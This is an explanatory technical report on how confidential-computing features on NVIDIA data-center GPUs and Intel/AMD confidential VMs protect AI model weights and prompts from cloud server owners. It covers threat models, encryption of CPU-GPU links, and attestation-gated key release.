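# Confidential Computing on Data-Center GPUs: Can Cloud Tenants Hide AI Models and Data from the Owner of the Machines?

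## What the owner of a rented AI server can see

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run software on someone else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the usual definition: the protection of data in use through computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The technology began on ordinary processors (CPUs). Since NVIDIA's H100 data-center chip, it also covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

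AI companies care about what a server's owner can see because many run their models on rented machines. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. SpaceX also develops Grok, a competing model. Google rents from SpaceX too, and SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these two rivals, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. So a developer's most valuable file may be stored on a competitor's hardware. The tenant (the customer that rents the servers) wants more than a contract to stop the owner (the company that owns and runs them) from looking at what is on them.

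### Who is involved, and what they rent

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models with confidential computing, names three parties. The model owner built the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture private. The data owner sends prompts, receives answers and wants to keep both private. The service provider supplies the machines. When Claude runs on Colossus 1, Anthropic is the model owner, Claude's users are the data owners and SpaceX is the service provider. A system may hide only the weights or only the prompts.

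What the owner can see also depends on what the customer buys. A tenant that rents bare capacity gets virtual machines, GPUs and storage, and installs its own software on them. A customer that buys a hosted model, through a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, only sends prompts to an interface, and the provider chooses the software.

That makes a hosted service harder to check. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that shared cloud services sold as "confidential" stay fully under the provider's control and that users can never meaningfully verify them. This is probably too strong for some newer products. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted model on dedicated machines, where the customer's software checks what is running before it sends a prompt. Much of the code is open to inspection, though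 some of the firmware underneath is not.

### Down through an ordinary server

Suppose a model owner rents a virtual machine on a GPU server with none of these protections switched on, copies in the weights and starts answering prompts. The server's owner can access the weights and prompts at every layer of the system.

The owner's staff have physical access to the rack, so they can pull out a drive or a GPU. They can also fit an interposer, a small circuit between processor and memory that records or changes the data passing between them. ANSSI assumes that an attacker with physical access can read and write memory without restriction and tamper with any link between components. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), cites work from 2020 and 2021 showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct neural networks from traffic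 on the memory bus and on PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU.

The management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard that staff use to restart the server or update its firmware remotely. It offers a route to the weights, even though they never need to pass through it. Whoever controls it may be able to install altered boot firmware, which runs before the operating system and can undermine everything that starts later. Gu and colleagues also list it among the channels an attacker can use to change the GPU's configuration.

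The host operating system also belongs to the owner. Its administrator can open files on the local disks, watch network traffic and inspect memory. Cohere warns that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

The hypervisor, the owner's software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and controls them, is probably the most convenient place for the owner to look. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's protections, it can read and write all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory, read the values inside the processor whenever the machine pauses, change the machine's code, and take a snapshot, which is a file containing the machine's complete state. The owner can let the machine carry on and search the file later for weights, prompts and encryption keys. Cloud companies guard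 against this with background checks and access audits, but these are rules for employees and don't limit what the hypervisor can do.

Owners have a decent reason to want a powerful hypervisor, because they can't trust their tenants either. NVIDIA points out that a tenant's program may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host.

The tenant nominally controls what runs inside the virtual machine, but ANSSI notes that the cloud company often supplies the firmware that boots it, and that customers often run the company's monitoring and configuration programs inside it. A monitoring program with administrator rights can open the weights file as easily as the tenant can. The company can also shut down, duplicate or reconfigure machines through a set of administrative interfaces called the control plane.

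The weights finally reach the GPU's memory, where they have to be in plaintext because the chip cannot multiply encrypted numbers. On an unprotected server, the hypervisor can read this memory too, and the weights and prompts cross PCIe unencrypted on their way there. Debugging features, such as dumping the GPU's memory to a file, give the owner another way to read the data.

### Why ordinary encryption stops short

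Careful tenants already encrypt their disks and network connections, which protects against someone who steals a drive or taps a cable. But a running program has to decrypt the data to use it. The weights and prompts are then unencrypted in memory, usually along with the disk key, and the hypervisor can read that memory. ANSSI notes that even when data is encrypted at rest and in transit, the provider still has unrestricted access to the memory of its customers' virtual machines. The exposure lasts as long as the model is serving users, because its weights stay in GPU memory the whole time.

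Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted, would hide prompts from the server's owner, but it is far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed 94.5 seconds on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight, just to read in 128 tokens (word fragments) with Llama-3-8B, a small model. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366.4 seconds for an input of the same length. Current designs such as Themis also leave the model's weights in plaintext on the server.

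### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Confidential computing instead lets the program work on unencrypted data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose hardware stops all other software, including the owner's, from accessing its contents. The memory chips hold only encrypted data. The processor decrypts the data when reading it and encrypts it again when writing it back, with a key that the hypervisor never has.

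A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a CPU's TEE, so the tenant can keep using ordinary software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still gives the CVM processor time and carries its data to and from the disk and the network, but it can't read the CVM's private memory.

A remote tenant can't see whether these protections are switched on, and can't rely on the owner's assurance if the owner is the suspect. Remote attestation lets the tenant check a signed report from the chip of which hardware and software are running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This secret and the first code the chip runs are together called the root of trust, because no later check can be trusted if someone steals the secret or subverts that code.

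Suppose a small company wants to run a translation model on one rented CVM, on a server with no GPU. It uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the key on a computer in its office. When the CVM starts, the processor computes a hash of the software loaded into the CVM, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one character. The processor then signs a report containing the hash and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside this CVM. The office computer verifies that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches the software the company approved. If both checks pass, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this CVM can decrypt it.

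If the owner had added code to copy the weights elsewhere, the hash would be different, the key would stay in the office, and the owner would have only an encrypted file they couldn't open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose essentially this exchange for large models. The check establishes which program is running but not whether that program is secure, so an approved program with a security hole still passes.

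### Reading, altering and stopping

Whether a workload is safe from the server's owner depends on whether the owner can read it, alter it, or stop it.

An owner who can alter the program inside a CVM could tamper with the model's answers. An owner who can't look into the CVM might also change the program so that it sends the weights out, so secrecy is only as good as the protection against tampering. ANSSI makes it a central requirement that the tenant verify both that the TEE is genuine and that the code inside is the code the tenant meant to run.

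Nobody in the field promises to prevent the owner of a machine from stopping a tenant's workload. Asad and colleagues observe that no design can guarantee availability against an adversary "who controls the power switch". According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can also delete the workload, block its network access or refuse to schedule it.

How well the protection prevents reading and altering depends a great deal on the attacker. A remote administrator, such as a rogue employee or an outsider with an employee's stolen login, has all the owner's software control over the host system, the hypervisor and the management controller, but no physical access to the machine. This is the attacker CVMs are designed to stop.

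A technician has brief hands-on access: some time alone with a server, whatever tools fit in a bag, and colleagues who may wonder what is going on. An owner with full custody is a different matter. Here the company itself has decided to break in. It can keep the machine for as long as it likes, buy laboratory equipment and ruin a few chips for practice. ANSSI puts both of these into a single class of "physical attacker", but an attack that needs weeks in a laboratory is a serious threat from the company and not much of one from the technician. (The chip's manufacturer is a further danger, since it may be able to copy the secrets on which everything else rests. Tenants simply have to trust it.)

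The designs promise much less against people who can touch the hardware. AMD's design, as Asad and colleagues describe it, treats technicians as untrusted only while the hardware is switched off, and it does not defend against probes attached to a running machine. The company that operates the hypervisor usually also houses the server, so a tenant has to trust that company not to probe the hardware, even though the design assumes it might spy through software.

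That may be a reasonable bet, because physical attacks take effort, involve more people and leave evidence, and a cloud company caught mounting one would have trouble finding customers. ANSSI still advises against the bet where the provider may be hostile, and recommends a provider the customer trusts or dedicated hardware in a controlled place. Its reasons also include software attacks, which researchers have regularly used to get around these protections in the ten years or so that the technology has existed. ANSSI nonetheless recommends turning on CVMs wherever they are available, as an extra layer of defense.

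### From CPU enclaves to the H100

A mobile-phone standard first formalized the TEE in 2006. Intel's SGX later brought the idea to general-purpose processors by splitting programs into an ordinary part and a protected part, the enclave. SGX was awkward for large programs and did not support GPUs, and AMD and then Intel moved on to protecting whole virtual machines. Academic designs for GPUs came before commercial ones. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changes to the GPU that would isolate its work from the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor. Volos and colleagues could not alter NVIDIA's chips, so they emulated the new hardware features and measured overheads of 17 to 33 percent. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed changing the connection between CPU and GPU instead. Gu and colleagues point out that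 this design, HIX, had no defense against hardware attacks on that connection or on the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's own engineers began with a feature that kept decrypted Hollywood films in an isolated region of GPU memory. They built a partial version for the Ampere generation of chips, which could hide data but not code, and in July 2023 NVIDIA released the full mode for the H100 as an early-access feature. The H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, which works only with a CVM on the CPU.

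## How NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are built

A CVM's protection covers only the CPU and its memory. The CPU blocks every outside device, including the GPU, from reading the CVM's memory. To extend the protection to the GPU, NVIDIA's design encrypts the weights again before sending them across PCIe, using keys that only the CVM and the GPU hold.

### The path of a block of weights

Suppose a tenant's CVM has passed attestation, received the key to its weights file and decrypted the file into its private memory. The tenant's program then uses CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, to copy a block of weights to an H100, just as it would on an unprotected machine.

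Normally the GPU would fetch the block itself through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read a computer's memory without involving the processor. Here it can't, so the CVM sets aside some ordinary shared memory as a staging buffer. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), calls this a bounce buffer. Both the GPU and the hypervisor can read it.

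NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM, encrypts the block and writes the result to the staging buffer. A copy engine, a circuit on the GPU that moves data, then pulls the encrypted block across PCIe. It checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into an area called the compute protected region. This region takes up most of the GPU's memory, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft.

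The weights stay there in plaintext while the model runs, and the GPU computes with them at its normal speed. Answers take the same route in reverse. A copy engine encrypts them into the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts them inside the CVM.

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to overwrite it with zeros. Once a tenant's virtual machine and its driver have shut down, the GPU locks until someone resets it. The reset wipes all its memory and keys, whether or not the next tenant wants confidential mode. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the GPU's memory stays locked until the wipe is complete. This stops cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and quickly reads whatever is left in memory.

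### Encryption, tags and counters

The copy engines use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a standard encryption method. It combines the secret key *K* with a number *n* that changes for every message, called the initialization vector (IV), to generate a stream of random-looking bits *S(K, n)*. The sender then combines the stream with the plaintext *P* using XOR, an operation that flips a bit of *P* wherever the stream has a 1:

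*C = P ⊕ S(K, n)*

The receiver knows *K* and *n*, generates the same stream and applies XOR again, which undoes the flips and gives back *P*.

The IV must never repeat under the same key. If the driver encrypted two blocks of weights with the same stream, the owner could XOR the two ciphertexts and the stream would cancel out:

*C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂*

That leaves an unencrypted mixture of the two plaintexts, and anyone who knew one could work out the other.

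AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If the owner changes even one bit in the staging buffer, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the block.

The owner might still record a valid block and send it again later. To prevent this, the CVM and the GPU each count the messages on a channel and use the count to set the IV. The receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own count. If the owner replays message 500 when the next message should be number 731, the GPU tries to decrypt it as number 731 and the tag check fails.

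The counter eventually runs out, and then the CVM and the GPU need new keys. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) warns that running out of IVs will crash applications in the eight-GPU mode on Hopper (the H100's generation), and recommends changing keys often where the mode allows it. The real limit must therefore be much lower than the 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages given by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. Probably only some of the 96 bits are used to count messages. Gu and colleagues found that several channels can share a copy engine's keys while keeping separate counters, so the remaining bits presumably identify the channel.

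### One handshake, 44 keys

The CVM and the GPU agree on their keys through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that devices use to identify each other and set up an encrypted session. The driver starts this exchange soon after loading.

The core of it is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret while someone else listens. In the textbook version, a large prime *p* and a number *g* are public. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. The hypervisor carries both messages but can't feasibly work out *a* or *b* from them, so it can't compute the result.

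A hostile hypervisor could gain more by impersonating the GPU than by listening. It could run one key exchange with the driver and another with the real GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU therefore also has to prove its identity through attestation, with a signature that traces back to NVIDIA.

The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them for an H100. Each of the chip's eight logical copy engines has four keys, because ordinary programs and the driver's privileged part each use one key for data going in and another for data coming out. The other 12 protect traffic with two of the GPU's internal processors, including commands, error reports and orders to wipe memory.

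Separate keys limit the damage from any one mistake. The hypervisor can't take a block that the GPU sent out and feed it back in as input, because the two directions use different keys. The keys also disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so an owner who recorded encrypted traffic and later removed the GPU shouldn't find anything on it that decrypts the recording.

### The small processors in charge

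Three small processors inside the GPU handle security, each with its own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, from code built permanently into the chip, and checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware it is about to run. Some servers have an extra chip, made by Microchip, that also checks the FSP's firmware.

The FSP then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which allocates the GPU's resources, takes instructions from the driver, and handles the GPU's side of the SPDM handshake. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory, where the hypervisor could change it. But the FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and that piece checks the rest, so the GPU should refuse to run an altered copy.

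The last one, SEC2, sets up the protected region, signs the attestation report and wipes memory, according to NVIDIA's patents as Gu and colleagues read them. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud instead say that the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved these jobs between processors as the design evolved. They argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That seems right, but the disagreement shows how little NVIDIA has published about which part does what. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its signals that a job is finished go back to the driver unprotected. Gu and colleagues found no explanation for this.

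Commands, like data, need protection, because an owner who could rewrite them could change what the GPU computes. A copy engine can decrypt commands, but it first needs a command telling it to do so. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver's memory-management component solves this problem. It sends SEC2 a fixed set of starter commands, which are signed but not encrypted because they contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signature, and the commands then install a short routine in protected memory. From then on, the driver encrypts each batch of commands, and the routine decrypts the batch inside the protected region and runs it.

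### Keeping the host out

A GPU normally opens ranges of addresses through which the CPU can read its memory, and the host could use them to get around the encryption. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region of memory and most of the control registers, but leaves it enough access to do things like reset the card. Testing has to determine how well the firewall blocks this access.

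The firewall also restricts the GPU's own circuits. The compute engines, which run the tenant's code, can't read or write anything outside the protected region. Copy engines can, but the hardware makes them encrypt whatever they take out. So a bug in a GPU program shouldn't be able to write plaintext weights to memory that the host can read.

The management controller keeps only basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and the GPU's performance counters, whose changes could reveal something about the workload.

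Developers need those counters to speed up their programs, so NVIDIA offers a third mode, DevTools, that turns them back on. NVIDIA's descriptions of this mode conflict. Nertney writes that the encryption stays on, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the protections as off, with the driver only following the same steps as if they were on. Tenants are safer assuming the protections are off. The attestation report records the mode, and according to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation.

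The machine's owner turns on confidential mode. The hypervisor or the management controller writes the setting to a memory chip on the card, and the GPU adopts it at the next reset. The owner's control over this setting is a limited risk, because the mode can't change while the GPU is running and the attestation report shows if the owner chose the wrong one.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a large model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests with Qwen3.5-397B, whose 397 billion weights occupy about 400 gigabytes at one byte each. Storing the weights alone would take at least five H100s. The GPUs in such a group exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, so NVLink needs protection too. NVIDIA has improved this protection considerably over three generations.

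| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted (PCIe, through a staging buffer) | Encrypted (PCIe, through a staging buffer; a direct encrypted link is planned) | Encrypted (NVLink chip-to-chip) |
| Links between GPUs | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's own memory | Plaintext | Probably plaintext | Unclear |
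| GPUs in one protected domain | 1 or 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |
| CPU it depends on | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | NVIDIA Vera |

Hopper was supposed to protect NVLink traffic better than the table suggests. In March 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a design in which one GPU would encrypt its data and send it over NVLink to an unprotected part of another GPU's memory, and the second GPU would then decrypt it. But when NVIDIA released Protected PCIe, a mode for eight Hopper GPUs, it dropped the NVLink encryption to gain speed. In this mode one CVM gets all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, so no other tenant shares the links. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links may still be able to read it or tamper with it. During ordinary use this traffic is mostly intermediate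 results, which may reveal more about the prompts than about the weights.

NVIDIA partly updated its white papers to match. In 2023 Nertney listed taps on both PCIe and NVLink among the attacks that the H100 would defeat. The 2025 version mentions only PCIe taps, but it still states that anything that enters or exits the GPU "must be encrypted", which isn't true of Protected PCIe. Its list of supported arrangements also omits two plans from 2023, support for Arm processors and letting several confidential tenants share one GPU.

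According to NVIDIA's reply in the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's NVLink has built-in encryption circuits that work at close to full speed. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited each CVM to one GPU. A customer on the forum later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

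Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is an entire rack that NVIDIA describes as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. StorageReview and VentureBeat report that every bus in the system carries encrypted traffic. Vera is NVIDIA's own Arm-compatible processor, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* quotes an NVIDIA briefing that credits Vera's confidential computing feature with making a rack-sized TEE possible. The tenant no longer depends on Intel or AMD to protect the CPU side, but a serious mistake at NVIDIA could now affect both the CPUs and the GPUs.

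NVIDIA also now offers an option without a shared hypervisor, called Confidential Bare Metal. It launched on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), and lets model developers run on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. Although the infrastructure provider still has physical possession of the servers, NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself and doesn't have to trust the provider.

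### Does Blackwell encrypt its own memory?

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. Its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA relies on the packaging to keep interposers out. Accounts differ on whether Blackwell encrypts its memory.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. Its memory chips are outside the GPU package, where they are easier to tap. The B200's memory is inside the package, and neither its entry in the release notes nor the 2025 white paper contains such a claim.

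The B200 most likely leaves its memory in plaintext, protected by the firewall and the packaging. The white paper mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but Nertney used almost the same words about the H100 in 2023, so they aren't evidence that NVIDIA has added memory encryption. NVIDIA says only that Rubin protects GPU "memory", which could mean encryption or just a firewall.

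### Trusted I/O

The staging buffer is a workaround that adds copying and software encryption. Gu and colleagues also warn that programmers can easily miss something when they have to decide which data to protect. A newer approach called Trusted I/O removes the buffer. The GPU reads and writes the CVM's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts all traffic on it.

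This depends on two further standards besides SPDM. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins and leaves a CVM's protected area. When the host assigns a GPU to a CVM, a trusted component on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If the CVM accepts it, the CPU lets the GPU access that CVM's private memory. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the GPU's requests carry a bit that marks them as trusted. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, keeps a protected table of each device's rights.

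The CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them and the software must all support the new standards. Gu and colleagues report that with version 590 of the driver, both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Trusted I/O as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another, and the second description was closer to the truth. Linux 6.19 added the first pieces of support in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. NVIDIA's published B300 tests used a driver newer than 590 but an older Linux, version 6.17, so they probably used staging buffers too.

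### What NVIDIA leaves out of the promise

Both white papers list "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service as out of scope. Of these, only the physical attacks affect secrecy. The papers list software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, replays, rollbacks to older software and "basic physical attacks" as in scope.

Neither paper draws a clear line between basic and sophisticated attacks. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on a bus such as PCIe or DDR, which connects the CPU to its ordinary memory. Gu and colleagues exclude opening up the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which they say has a high chance of destroying the chip. Many attacks fall between these two, such as fault injection, where an attacker might disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention that Hopper has countermeasures against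 fault injection, but the white papers don't list it as a threat.

NVIDIA also can't keep its promise about DDR memory on its own, because that memory belongs to the CPU and its protection depends on Intel or AMD. NVIDIA counts probes on a running machine as in scope, but AMD's design does not cover them. The tenant's weights pass through the CPU's memory before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues stress that anyone who breaks into the CVM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too, because the CVM controls the GPU and holds its keys.

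NVIDIA warns in its release notes that in Protected PCIe mode the keys can't change until the tenant restarts the virtual machine, so a sophisticated attacker could collect a lot of ciphertext and try to break the encryption. NVIDIA advises users to read the research on heavily used AES keys and decide how much risk they can accept.

Both NVIDIA and AMD therefore claim to protect against a remote administrator. NVIDIA also claims to protect against a technician with an interposer, but AMD does not. An owner with full custody of the machines, a laboratory and spare chips can mount attacks that neither company claims to stop.

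### Closed firmware

Design documents describe what NVIDIA intended to encrypt, who should hold the keys and which parts of the chip may access plaintext, but they don't prove that the firmware behaves this way. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but not of the firmware on the GPU's security processors or the central parts of CUDA. It also encrypts its firmware, so independent reviewers can't easily search it for weaknesses. Nertney writes that NVIDIA began doing this with the T4, an earlier GPU, to make such searches harder for attackers.

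NVIDIA's signature on firmware proves where the firmware came from, but not that it wipes memory when it should or keeps every plaintext block inside the protected region.

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the system from patents, talks, open code and intercepted function calls. The part they could observe least was the copying of user data, including model weights. They saw CUDA request the copy engines' keys and intercepted its calls to an encryption library, but the copying itself happens inside closed software, and they call their account of it "reasoned speculation".

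## How attestation decides who receives the keys

The encryption between the CVM and the GPU protects the weights only if both ends are genuine and run the right software. Tenants check this through attestation, and they can enforce the check by withholding the key to their weights until it passes. Engineers call this attested key release.

Suppose a developer wants to run a large model on an owner's server with eight B200s. The developer builds an image, a file containing the CVM's operating system, NVIDIA's driver and the program that runs the model. It then encrypts the weights and copies the image and the encrypted weights to the owner's disks. The image isn't secret, because it contains neither weights nor keys. The key that decrypts the weights stays with a key service, a program on a computer in the developer's building, which will release the key only to this image running on approved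 chips.

### How a GPU proves its identity

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip. Gu and colleagues found that when an H100 starts, it combines this key with hashes of some of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Changing that firmware changes the attestation key, so a key that an attacker extracted through a bug in old firmware shouldn't match the one that newer firmware uses.

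The verifier, the program that checks the reports, needs proof that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. The proof is a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key:

1. The attestation certificate covers the attestation key. The GPU signs it with the device identity key.
2. The device identity certificate covers this particular chip.
3. The provisioner certificate covers the NVIDIA authority that signs the chips' identity certificates.
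4. The model certificate connects that authority to NVIDIA's root.
5. The root certificate ends the chain. NVIDIA signs it with its own root key.

The verifier gets the first two from the GPU and the others from the driver. A malicious driver could supply a fake root with a fake chain below it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The chips' certificates effectively never expire. In a sample result from an Intel guide to GPU attestation (2026), they run until the end of the year 9999. So if someone stole a chip's key, NVIDIA could withdraw its approval only by revoking the certificate.

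### 64 measurements and their reference values

If the chain is valid, the verifier requests a report and sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU signs the nonce along with the report, so the owner can't submit an old report made before the machine was altered. The report contains 64 measurements, each a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the versions of the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

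The verifier needs to know the expected hashes. Whenever NVIDIA builds a new driver or VBIOS, it generates a file of reference values, signs it and puts it on a public server. According to NVIDIA, these values cover the hardware configuration, the VBIOS, the small programs that the driver loads onto the chip, and the GPU's state during and after startup. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the matching files, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them and compares the measurements with the reference values. The GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match.

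### Why the CPU has to sign a report too

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum modified the kernel driver, the part of NVIDIA's software that runs with full privileges inside the CVM, and the GPU still passed attestation. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the "driver" reference values cover only the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver itself. Because that driver holds the keys for everything that crosses PCIe, a malicious version could leak the weights while the GPU passed every test.

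The CPU's report fills this gap, because its hash covers what the hypervisor loads when the CVM starts, including the boot firmware. If that software checks the disk against a known value before using it, the CPU's report indirectly covers the disk too, including the NVIDIA driver stored on it.

Programs loaded later need to be identified separately. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own product, where one CVM runs many customer programs in containers. Two containers on the same CVM had the same attestation even if they ran different code, so either could have fetched the other's secrets. The company had to add its own way of identifying each program. The developer in the example avoids the problem by putting the whole serving program into the image.

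Checking both reports together is called composite attestation. In Intel's version, software inside the CVM collects reports from the CPU and up to eight GPUs and sends them to an Intel service. That service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verification service, then returns one signed result containing both outcomes. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns nothing, and the developer's CVM has to wait for its key. Intel can also check the GPUs with a local verifier, but that still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data. The CPU and GPU reports should both include a fresh nonce, although this alone doesn't prove the chips are in the same server.

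### Releasing the key

The owner now starts the developer's CVM. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange that follows, which is much like the one for the small company's translation model. This time the CVM must answer the verifier's nonce with reports from the GPUs as well as the CPU, and the verifier checks them all against the reference values and the developer's policy. If everything passes, the key service sends the weights' key, encrypted so that only this CVM can decrypt it.

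Many systems add a second layer, called envelope encryption. The key that decrypts the weights is encrypted with another key, which never leaves the key service. The CVM sends the encrypted key to the service, which decrypts it and returns it in a form that only the CVM can read. This lets the service log every request.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated version of this design on Dell servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Software from the security company Fortanix handles the attestation and releases the key.

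### What happens if the owner cheats

If the owner adds code to the image, the key service withholds the key. Much smaller changes have the same effect. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to confirm that a CVM gets no key if it starts with different boot firmware or a different number of virtual processors. Confidential AI's system also withholds the key from an approved program that starts with different command-line options.

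Old firmware is harder to catch. The verifier looks up the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so an outdated version can match its own values. NVIDIA keeps old entries available. A page by the IETF, the main internet standards body, shows an H100 driver from the 535 series on NVIDIA's list, while Intel's sample result comes from the newer driver 590. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind an old file, the check fails. Otherwise, the developer needs to set a minimum version in its own policy. This is easy because the GPU's verdict includes both version numbers. The same policy can cover the processor's security firmware, since the CPU's report includes its version.

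The developer's own old images are a similar danger. If last year's image had a security hole and its hash is still on the approved list, the owner can start that image, let it receive the key and break in through the hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and warn developers to remove an image's access when they retire it.

The owner might instead turn protection off. Without TDX or SEV-SNP, the machine can't produce a valid CPU report, so the key service withholds the keys. If only the GPU's confidential mode is off, the CPU report can still be valid, so the policy has to require a GPU report as well. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists this case, along with expired reference data, among the tests that must end in a refusal. The tenant shouldn't rely on the host to say whether the mode is on, since the answer may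 be false. A reply in the forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends checking from inside the CVM and repeating the attestation periodically.

### Does the GPU enforce the check?

In confidential mode, the GPU starts out as "not ready" and doesn't accept work until someone runs a command inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) to mark it ready. Passing attestation doesn't change this setting. According to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software, the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". An administrator inside the CVM can run the command even if the attestation check failed or never took place. Google Cloud tells its customers to run it after every reboot.

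Only the guest software enforces the wait for a pass, but that software is part of the image the CPU measures. If the developer's startup script attests the GPUs and shuts down when one fails, the owner can't delete that step without changing the CPU's measurement, and the key service would then withhold the key.

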